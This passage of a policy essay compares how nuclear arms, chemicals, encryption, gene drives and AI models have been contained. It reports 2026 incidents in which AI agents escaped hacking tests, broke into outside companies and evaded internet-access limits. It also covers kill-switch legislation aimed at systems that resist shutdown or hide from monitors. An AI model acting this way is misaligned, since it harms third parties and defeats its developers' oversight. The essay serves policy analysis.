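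This is a good example of using an adaptation buffer, since defenders found the gap and mostly closed it before anyone was known to have exploited it. The remaining 3 per cent is a reason to check customers as well as sequences.

### The case for publishing anyway

Low cost is only one argument for open models. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to a company abroad. Speakers of a language that big developers neglect can adapt one to their needs. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, help small firms compete, and spread the power to shape AI beyond a few companies and countries. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

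The export order of June 2026 strengthened the case for open-weight models. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access within hours, a risk that firms using an open model did not face.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated, saying that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

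Both positions are right about some defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't. The disagreement is about the slowest defenders, and about how much a particular model adds to what attackers already have. The great majority of open models add very little, so restricting them would sacrifice real benefits for almost no gain in safety.

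The hard cases are the few open-weight models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set their warning levels lower for these than for closed models, because no later safeguard will make up for a mistake. The advice carries some weight because three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and has a commercial interest in publishing them. But it isn't binding, so a competitor can ignore it.

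### What Washington and Beijing allow

The American export exemption for freely available software has protected open models as well as published attack toolkits. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged American companies to release open models, partly in the hope that these would become the standard in business and research worldwide. An executive order the same month set up a programme to promote exports of American chips, models and applications together.

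The June 2026 order therefore went against a policy of selling American AI abroad, and it applied only to closed models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models for hacking risk also doesn't cover open models so far. The scheme therefore leaves out the models that the government couldn't recall.

China's government also favours openness. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports open-source development, and most of the leading open models are now Chinese. Beijing does restrict exports of some AI technology, and its controls on recommendation algorithms gave it a say over the sale of TikTok's American business. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to someone in Brazil running a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese standards body, has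 recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on clearer rules for disclosing risks and prohibiting certain uses.

If the United States banned its companies from publishing weights, GLM and DeepSeek would remain available, and American users would probably turn to them. China would face the same problem if it banned its companies from doing so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the risks of open models an "area of mutual interest" because a copy released in either country can do harm in both.

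Companies may choose to withhold model weights even if no government orders them to. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through their developers' services, although both companies had built their reputations partly on open models. But the weights of Meta's earlier Llama models still circulate.

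## Gene drives and AI agents: technologies that act without an operator

Published model weights do nothing until someone runs them, but once wild mosquitoes carry a gene drive, it spreads through their descendants without further human help. Its purpose can be as narrow as making one kind of mosquito rarer, so it shows how autonomy affects containment when a technology isn't general-purpose.

### How a gene drive spreads

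Mosquitoes, like people, have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and pass on one at random. If only one copy carries a modification, about half the offspring inherit it. A gene drive cuts the ordinary copy in the cells that produce eggs or sperm, and those cells repair the cut using the modified copy as a template. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the modification.

Let *p* be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of that gene in the population. Let *c* be the conversion rate, the proportion of ordinary copies that the drive replaces in animals with one copy of each kind. If the animals mate at random, a fraction p² of them have two modified copies and 2p(1 − p) have one of each. Without a drive, half the eggs and sperm of the mixed group would carry the modification, but with one the fraction is (1 + c)/2. The frequency in the next generation is therefore:

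p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) × (1 + c)/2 = p + c p(1 − p)

For an ordinary gene *c* is zero, so the frequency stays where it was, apart from chance. Suppose instead that *c* is 0.95 and the drive starts at 1 per cent:

| Generation | Gene drive | Ordinary neutral gene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.7% | About 1% |
| 4 | 13.5% | About 1% |
| 6 | 42% | About 1% |
| 7 | 65% | About 1% |
| 8 | 87% | About 1% |
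| 10 | 99.8% | About 1% |

If a mosquito generation takes about a month, the drive goes from rare to dominant in seven months. In people, the same seven generations would take nearly two centuries, so a gene drive would be far too slow to work as a weapon against human bodies. However, one aimed at useful insects could still damage farming.

While the drive is rare, its frequency almost doubles each generation. Starting with a tenth as many modified mosquitoes therefore delays the drive's spread by only three or four generations. A few escaped insects may well die before they breed, but if they don't, their escape could have much the same effect as a deliberate release.

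The calculation assumes that the drive does its carriers no harm, which isn't true of a drive meant to shrink a population. Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford, uses a drive that disrupts a gene called *doublesex*, which female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with one modified copy can still breed and pass it on, but those with two can't lay eggs, so the drive spreads before the population falls. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that it controlled mosquitoes in large indoor cages over the course of a year. In December 2025 the researchers published a second version that also makes most offspring male. It eliminated caged populations without producing resistance. A wild population is far larger, so it has many more chances to produce a mutation that the drive can't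 cut.

### Two barriers in the laboratory

In early 2015 Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, at the University of California, San Diego, showed that a genetic change could spread itself in fruit flies. These flies escape easily and find wild mates almost anywhere. That summer more than twenty researchers, including Bier, recommended in *Science* that laboratories use at least two independent barriers to prevent accidental releases.

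A barrier can be physical, such as sealed cages behind double doors, or ecological, such as keeping a tropical species in a city where it would die outdoors. Laboratories can also use a strain that can't breed with wild animals. Researchers can build molecular barriers into the drive itself, for example by putting its components in separate places in the genome so that they don't spread together, or by aiming it at a stretch of DNA that only the laboratory strain has.

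Suppose each of two barriers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in a million. But if the barriers are two doors and the same technician props both open, they fail together, so the rule works best when the barriers are of different kinds.

Later guidance extended the caution beyond the laboratory. In 2016 the US National Academies recommended testing in stages and concluded that nobody yet knew enough to justify a release. In 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States has never joined, called for case-by-case risk assessment and, where appropriate, the consent of the indigenous peoples and local communities a release might affect. Since September 2024, US National Institutes of Health guidelines have set a minimum containment level for gene drive research.

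Testing in stages works well until the first field trial. NewsGhana's *Inside the science* describes researchers moving from small cages to larger indoor spaces that mimic natural conditions, with mathematical models to predict how the modification would spread. It also notes that few people in the world know how to modify the mosquito embryos, which for now somewhat limits who can do the work. A drug company can stop a trial by withholding the next dose, but a self-sustaining drive may keep spreading after even a small release in the field.

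### Drives that run out

Some researchers are therefore designing drives that stop by themselves. In a *daisy-chain* drive, one element carries the useful change but copies itself only when a second element is present, and the second copies itself only when a third is. Nothing copies the third, so only half the offspring inherit it, and it gradually disappears if it even slightly harms the insects that carry it. The second element then stops spreading, followed by the first. Another design spreads only where more than a certain share of the population carries it. If a few carriers strayed into the next valley, the drive would die out there, and people could reverse the change by releasing enough ordinary insects.

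The closest outdoor example is a trial of genetically engineered mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. The biotechnology company Oxitec put modified eggs on private land in the Florida Keys, in the first open-air study of such mosquitoes in the United States. The males that hatch mate with wild females and have only sons. Oxitec collected more than 22,000 eggs from its traps and reported that all of them hatched as males, according to Popular Science's *The first US trial to release GMO mosquitoes just ended*. The gene that kills females lasted only about three generations.

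Disappearing after three generations makes the mosquitoes safer, but anyone who wants lasting results has to keep buying and releasing them. That may suit a wealthy county in Florida better than thousands of African villages. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa. Much of the appeal of a self-sustaining drive is that it would reach places health workers rarely do.

### Burkina Faso says no

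Nobody has yet released a gene drive mosquito. Target Malaria hopes to run a field trial in an African country by 2030, but its work is already disputed. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government suspended the project's work there and later ended it, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*, which relays a SciDev.Net report, adds that Target Malaria says it had followed national law since 2012.

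Ali Tapsoba, a spokesperson for a coalition in Burkina Faso that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium on the research because reducing mosquito numbers could affect the environment unpredictably. Federica Bernardini of Imperial College replies in NewsGhana that studies suggest other species could fill the same role without carrying malaria. In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild organisms.

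Work continues elsewhere, and Uganda has approved importing a modified strain without a gene drive for indoor study. In June 2026, Tanzanian scientists presented at a conference their own gene drive technology, meant to stop mosquitoes transmitting malaria (The Citizen's *Tanzania scientists develop gene-drive mosquito technology in major malaria breakthrough*). Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, says each country should assess the evidence and make the final decision itself. He also asks who would pay for any harm and whether anyone could stop a release.

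Burkina Faso could shut the project down because no gene drive had left the laboratory. A government that objected to a neighbour's release of gene-drive mosquitoes would not have that option, since the insects cross borders. National approval is therefore enough for laboratory work but not for releasing a self-sustaining drive outdoors.

### How autonomous is an AI agent?

A gene drive is autonomous in that it keeps going without direction, but it makes no choices and cuts the same stretch of DNA in every mosquito. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, draws on a stricter definition by the standard AI textbook's authors, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it observes and learns. By that definition, a gene drive has almost no autonomy, while an AI agent that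 tries a new approach after a failure has some.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they treat it as a matter of degree. They adapt their six levels from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. An agent that handles a company's invoices could be at any of them:

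| Level | An invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|
| A.0, none | Enters only what the clerk dictates |
| A.1, restricted | Reads the invoices, while the clerk directs everything else |
| A.2, partial | Reads invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments, while the clerk watches |
| A.3, intermediate | Does most of the work but asks the clerk to decide which bills to pay |
| A.4, high | Pays routine bills alone and passes odd ones to the clerk |
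| A.5, full | Pays everything, and nobody checks |

The other three dimensions are generality, goal complexity and efficacy, which is how much an agent can change its surroundings. Goal complexity is roughly how many steps and trade-offs a task involves, and one way to estimate it is by how long the task would take a person. Efficacy depends on the agent's powers and on where it uses them. An agent with limited powers scores E.1 in a resettable simulation, E.2 if it can affect the world only through people, and E.3 if it can move physical objects itself. An agent with full control of a physical environment scores E.5.

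An agent that breaks into another company's computers fits none of these settings well. It has left the simulation and needs no human go-between, but it may never touch a physical object. The bigger problem is that the score depends on where the agent is, and in 2026 developers were sometimes wrong about that.

### Tests that reached real companies

On 11 July 2026 OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a test of their hacking ability that should have been isolated. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that the test used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken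 part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

How far the agents acted on their own depends partly on how the hack is described. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* says that they hacked Hugging Face "without human direction". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. The agents' choice of target is what should worry regulators, because a company can supervise actions it ordered much more easily than actions it didn't.

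On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three outside organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, the same month that an agent in an OpenAI training run got round limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot.

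The companies responded by stopping some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models and stopped testing and running them with access to tools. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the chatbot incident, while AP linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

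These expensive decisions suggest that the companies took the incidents seriously, but the companies also decided what to pause and when to restart. Gene drive researchers also wrote their own rules at first, and their two-barrier rule would suit hacking tests. A developer could run a test on computers with no internet connection and have a separate team watch for any attempt to get online. A single wrong setting alone would then not put a real company at risk.

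### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents the bill as a rule for the most powerful systems. The bill is probably not the knee-jerk reaction to a single incident that Reason calls it, because the draft Lieu posted is dated 13 July and OpenAI didn't disclose its role in the breach until 21 July.

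The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

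Whether a model meets a price threshold depends on the going rate for computing. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That comes to $62 million at $2 an hour, well below the threshold, and $124 million at $4 an hour. However, the department would have to revise the definitions every year, so it could extend them to cheaper models.

The department could issue an order once it had determined that one of these had occurred:

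- A system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system did something its developer or operator didn't intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage.
- A system hid an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- A system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

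The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would have to warn users as far as practicable and preserve the model's weights. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. This procedure is much clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June, when it had to switch off two models because of a private letter with no published criteria.

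But the bill might not have covered the breach that its sponsors cite. All four kinds of incident count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A court might decide that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The unreleased model would still be an obstacle to coverage, since the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. Congress could fix this by counting any unauthorised access to an outsider's computers as an incident, wherever it began.

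The bill would also add least where companies already control their models. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, though no statute required it to have that ability. By contrast, a developer can't shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. The bill would be most useful for large experiments inside a company, where hundreds of agents may be running without anyone outside knowing, but it may not cover those experiments.

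Thierer doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough. The Hugging Face attack lasted three days, so a company could lawfully report a similar one after it was over. He also expects companies to meet the government's minimum and then stop competing on safety. That could happen, but OpenAI and Anthropic were free to compete on safety before July, and their agents still got out.

A separate bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. In September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a switch into "drug prescription analysis". Lieu's cost threshold would exempt most such programs,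 but a program built on a large model would stop working if the model were shut down. Under Lieu's bill, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to an earlier version or a backup.

Lieu told CNBC in August that further unauthorised hacks had made the bill more urgent (Congressman Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). The bill was still in committee in late November and, like the other federal AI bills, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership that month, so he will be well placed to try again.

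### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that the worst dangers come from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He would make legal duties depend on this combination. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful, and in some cases personal criminal liability. A judge could also order them to stop.

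If a system clearly lacked one of the three properties, or its developer could guarantee that it was manageable, the usual rule would apply, and a victim would have to show that the developer was at fault. Aguirre's examples are a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability, and a highly capable general system that does little on its own. He proposes later turning these categories into tiers of regulation, with safety guarantees required before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. He hopes companies would respond by building powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties.

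The scheme has an advantage over the Kill Switch Act for July's breach. If a court found that OpenAI's agents had all three properties, Hugging Face could claim its losses without proving carelessness, whether or not the agents had been in a test.

But it is hard to assign a fixed level of autonomy to a model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and setting. A model that only answers questions would qualify for the lighter rule until a customer connected it to a program that let it browse, spend money and run for a week. A court would then have to decide whether the developer or the customer had created the dangerous combination. Aguirre concedes that it is difficult to draw hard lines here. The law could classify each deployed system instead of the model, but then developers would know less about their liability in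 advance.

Liability is also limited, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $500 million, so the gamble may still look attractive. Criminal penalties and court orders would help to compensate for this limit, which is presumably why Aguirre includes them.

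The three properties also leave out offensive potential. WannaCry spread by itself but was narrow and not at all intelligent, so on these criteria alone it would qualify for the lighter rule. Aguirre separately suggests a ban on AI development that is dangerous in itself, including systems that replicate themselves or are designed to escape. That is sensible, but the grading then needs a separate list of dangers to supplement it.

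### What an agent needs to keep going

Like a gene drive, an AI agent can keep acting after its developer has stopped paying attention, and in places its developer never chose. The agent can also do lasting damage, since switching it off doesn't recover the data it has copied.

The comparison fails because gene drives and AI agents need different things to survive. A gene drive needs only mosquitoes, which reproduce at no cost and which nobody can switch off. An agent needs computers, electricity and, for now, specialised hardware. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 670 gigabytes, some forty times the memory of an ordinary laptop, so an escaped agent of that size couldn't run on home computers the way a virus does. It would have to find a data centre and keep using it without anyone noticing the load or the bill. Smaller models need less hardware, so this protection will weaken as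 they improve.

Even a program that spreads from machine to machine can have an off switch. A researcher halted WannaCry on the day it broke out by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading, though the computers it had already locked stayed locked. The switch was a lucky find, and defenders can't count on future attackers to include one.

Aguirre's proposal for AI chips would work more like a daisy-chain drive. The chips would run only while someone kept renewing their licence, so a model would stop if the renewals stopped. He believes the relevant chips already have the security features needed for a first version. He would also set legal caps on computing. He admits that the caps would cover smaller and smaller machines as hardware gets faster, that better algorithms could force the caps down or make them irrelevant, and that people would object to the surveillance.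 They would have reason to object, because whoever issues the licences could also switch off a model used by a hospital or a critic.

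## What made some technologies easier to contain than others

Eight decades after the first nuclear test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, whereas anyone with a smartphone has strong encryption. The cases in between are harder to rank. This table's entries for offensive potential and autonomy are judgements, since no common scale covers both a nerve agent and a language model.

| Technology | Legitimate uses | Choke point | Can outsiders tell harmful use from harmless? | Cost of copying | Offensive potential | Autonomy | How control fared |
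|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None for the bomb, few for enrichment | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Yes for a warhead; only with inspections for enrichment | Very high | Extreme | None | Well, though inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium |
| Toxic chemicals | Thousands | Large plants, some ingredients | Often, from quantities and equipment | Moderate | High | None | Declared arsenals destroyed, some attacks since |
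| Pathogens | Many | DNA suppliers, in part | Rarely | Low, given a sample | Potentially extreme | High if contagious | A ban without inspectors |
| Encryption | Nearly everything online | None | No | Almost nothing | Low | None | Most export limits dropped in 2000 |
| Hacking tools | Security testing and research | Commercial sellers, in part | Only by knowing who gave permission | Almost nothing | High until someone repairs the flaw | Varies; some spread unaided | Narrow export rules, serious leaks |
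| Closed AI models | Too many to list | The developer's servers | Sometimes, from requests and accounts | Almost nothing, but only for someone with the weights | Rising | Low without tools | Two models switched off within hours |
| Open-weight AI models | Too many to list | None after release | No | Almost nothing | Some months behind closed models | Low without tools | No recall possible |
| Gene drives | One or a few each | Laboratories, until release | Mostly, from the DNA they target | Nothing after release | Low against people, higher against farming | Very high | No wild release so far |
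| AI agents | Too many to list | Computing power | Partly, from records of their actions | Same as the model inside | Depends on model and tools | High | Broke out of tests in 2026 |

The number of uses a technology has explains less than one might expect about how easily it can be contained. Governments destroyed whole arsenals of toxic chemicals despite their thousands of legitimate uses, while hacking tools have few such uses and still leak. Offensive potential may even make a technology easier to control, because governments accept burdens and inspections to stop a nuclear bomb that they would never accept to stop an encrypted message. Gene drives provide little evidence so far about how autonomy affects containment, because the difficult part of containing them begins with a release.

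The number of rules doesn't explain much either. Harris's 2016 list has 27 kinds of measure for governing nuclear, biological and information technology. Information technology had only five of them, nuclear technology had 21 and part of another, and biology had 25. But nuclear technology had international inspectors, which biology lacked, and that difference probably mattered more than all the codes of conduct.

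### Detection and disclosure

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), give the explanation that best fits the table for why governments accept inspectors for some technologies and refuse them for others. Almost every weapon has a civilian relative, so being dual-use can't by itself explain why some arms control succeeds. They look instead at two properties that vary across technologies.

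*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and place of deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. If the versions are hard to tell apart, a government needs more information from spies or on-site inspectors to detect cheating.

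*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be higher when each extra unit is cheap. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector learns by accident. Suppose two countries agree to ban armed drones, and an inspector visits a factory that makes drones for farmers. To check that none carries weapons, she has to look at the production line. She also sees the design of a battery system that a competitor would like to copy, and learns how many drones the factory could make in a war, which would help an enemy choose targets. A government might therefore refuse the visit even if it had complied with the ban.

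Cheating is a problem of *detection* and the inspector's extra knowledge is a problem of *disclosure*. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments can usually handle one of them but not both:

| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology |
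| Many uses | Agreement possible with few or no inspections. Example: warships | "Dead zone", where agreements fail. Example: hacking tools |

Nuclear technology has been easier to contain partly because inspections reveal little about a country's other weapons, such as tanks or aircraft. Inspectors do need close access, because an enrichment plant can serve civilian or military purposes. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. According to Vaynman and Volpe, they worried only about nuclear trade secrets, and they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

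Chemicals have many civilian uses, which makes them harder to contain, but armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units. Inspecting a civilian plant such as an ink factory therefore exposes trade secrets but few military ones. Chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections, which may be why the Chemical Weapons Convention has so many thresholds and time limits.

### Missiles, satellites and battleships

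To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. They judged that 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. That result looks almost too good, and the same two people judged both the technologies and the outcomes. They count motor vehicles as strong support because no treaty limits them, but their table doesn't record that anyone considered such a treaty. They rate early firearms as neutral, although no treaty limited those either.

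In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. Because the two were now easier to tell apart, the Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

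Spy satellites had also improved by then, and the Soviet arsenal had caught up with the American one, so there are other possible explanations. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 US intelligence report credited the visible differences between the rockets. This is decent evidence, though better cameras surely made those differences easier to see.

Anti-satellite weapons became harder to contain as they became harder to distinguish from other spacecraft. In the 1960s officials could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly easily, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. After the Apollo programme, the United States and the Soviet Union turned to space stations and other craft that could manoeuvre close to objects in orbit, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the list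 of banned weapons to include the American space shuttle, and the Americans refused. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might help but that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

The same two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 and another, with highly intrusive inspections, in 1987. Bad relations alone therefore can't explain why they failed to reach a deal on satellites in those years.

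A widely used technology can still be easy to limit if its military version is easy to recognise. Ships carried most of the world's trade in the 1920s, but heavy guns and armour distinguished a battleship from a merchant ship. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleship tonnage without inspections, because each navy could watch its rivals' shipyards.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from outside, and anything that reveals its purpose will be in its code. An inspector would need access to the system's inner workings. But armies and companies will use AI in so many other systems that a government would fear this access revealing far more than the treaty required.

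Hacking tools are already in the dead zone, but they are weaker support for the theory than they seem. Harris has a simpler explanation for the lack of a treaty banning them, which is that governments want to use them, often without revealing who attacked. Both explanations fit, so the case doesn't show which is right. The satellite talks are better evidence because both sides saw a danger in the arms race and kept returning to negotiations.

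The forecast for AI also has limits. It concerns treaties between rival states, and a government that regulates companies at home has less reason to fear that its inspectors are spies. Vaynman and Volpe also deliberately left out components such as microprocessors, so we can't tell from their data whether controls on AI chips would fail the same way controls on AI software would.

One proposal is for governments to limit what countries do with AI instead of what they possess, because an attack on a hospital's computers, for example, is visible even if the program behind it is secret. Supporters of this approach admit that other countries can respond only after the damage is done.

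### Four obstacles that generality creates

Vaynman and Volpe explain why treaties fail, but a general technology can also be hard to control for reasons that have little to do with spying. There are at least four obstacles to control, and they don't always occur together.

Harmful uses of a technology can be hard to detect because they can look like harmless ones, and this problem is severe for encryption and language models. Generality doesn't always cause it, as the battleships show, and a narrow technology such as uranium enrichment can have it too. The difficulty of detection depends more on what an outsider can observe than on how many uses the technology has.

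A ban may also forfeit all of a technology's benefits. American limits on encryption weakened protection for foreign shoppers as well as smugglers, and the order against Fable 5 cut off every customer. The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample, because substitutes for the banned chemicals delivered most of the same benefits. Computing in general has no substitute, but a hospital that loses one AI model can often use another, so banning a single model sacrifices much less than banning the technology.

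Many users and industries may resist regulation, but the number of people affected is a poor guide to how hard they fight. A small group with a lot to lose can lobby more effectively than millions of people who would each lose a little. The chemical industry is enormous, yet it accepted inspections. According to Harris, American biotechnology and drug companies opposed inspections during the failed attempt to add them to the biological weapons treaty. Exporting nuclear reactors is a narrow business, but the few countries that do it have resisted tighter conditions on their sales.

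Finally, nobody can list a general technology's uses in advance, so safety evidence from one use may not apply to the next. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint, develops this argument for policing but reports no new measurements.

A police force can test a face recognition program by showing it thousands of pairs of photographs, counting the false matches, and checking whether it makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than another. A second force can learn from the results because the program will do the same task there. Relins and Birks argue that developers have to do much of this work when they build a narrow system, since they can't train it without first deciding what a correct answer is.

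Suppose an officer asks a general-purpose model to summarise a witness statement. Every sentence in the summary may be true, yet the model may have left out the detail that mattered. Two experienced detectives could disagree about whether that was an error. Even a good summary would be little evidence of how well the model sorts reports of domestic violence, which another officer might ask it to do the same afternoon. Each new use takes only the time to type a request, so uses can multiply much faster than anyone can study them.

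Human review doesn't fully solve the problem, because the officer has to read the whole statement to be sure that nothing important is missing, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks therefore want police forces to prefer narrow tools where they can and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks.

Relins and Birks's argument is strongest for open-ended writing. If a police force uses a general model only to copy number plates out of statements, it can check 1,000 statements by hand and calculate an error rate, much as it would for a narrow program. They would still treat this as general-purpose AI for safety purposes, which seems too strict for a task with a clear right answer. They are right, though, that a test result applies only to the version tested, and the supplier may soon change the model.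 They also concede that narrow systems have a poor record in criminal justice, so being testable didn't make those systems fair.

Electricity is also a general-purpose technology, and nobody in 1890 could have listed its uses, but safety evidence accumulated because engineers could test one appliance at a time. A regulator could partly do the same for language models by approving specific products built on them, although employees could still use a general chatbot instead.

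The Chemical Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose, so it covers uses nobody has listed. Lawmakers can therefore write a ban even when a technology's uses are open-ended, but that open-endedness makes it much harder to certify that the technology is safe.

### Generality or cheap copying?

All four obstacles concern generality, but the most general technologies in the table are also among the easiest to copy. Montgomery argues that storing technology in digital form makes its spread much harder to stop or even slow. Perhaps encryption and AI are hard to control mainly because they are software.

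Two general-purpose language models from June 2026 come close to a controlled comparison. Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5, but Z.ai could not recall GLM-5.2 after publishing its weights. Fable 5 was the more capable model, but who had copies mattered more for control. Nobody could recall the leaked tool behind WannaCry either, even though it was a narrow technology.

If copying matters more than generality, governments should be able to control a general-purpose technology that is hard to copy, such as advanced AI chips. The same chip can train a language model, recommend videos or simulate a nuclear explosion, but it can't be downloaded, and very few companies can make one. BOFIT (2026), a bulletin from a Bank of Finland research institute, names Nvidia, AMD and Intel as chip suppliers that American rules restrict. It also notes that the Dutch company ASML limits exports to China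 of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

Earlier controls on high-performance computers show that hardware can also be hard to contain. Montgomery counts them among the failures, along with controls on encryption. American officials repeatedly raised the limits in the 1990s because ordinary computers kept catching up with them. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as fast enough for the government to classify it as a weapon. A speed limit on a general-purpose product has to keep rising because the mass market pays for constant improvement.

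### How the chip controls have held

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below the limits. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* (2026) reports that the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025 and that the Trump administration never enforced it.

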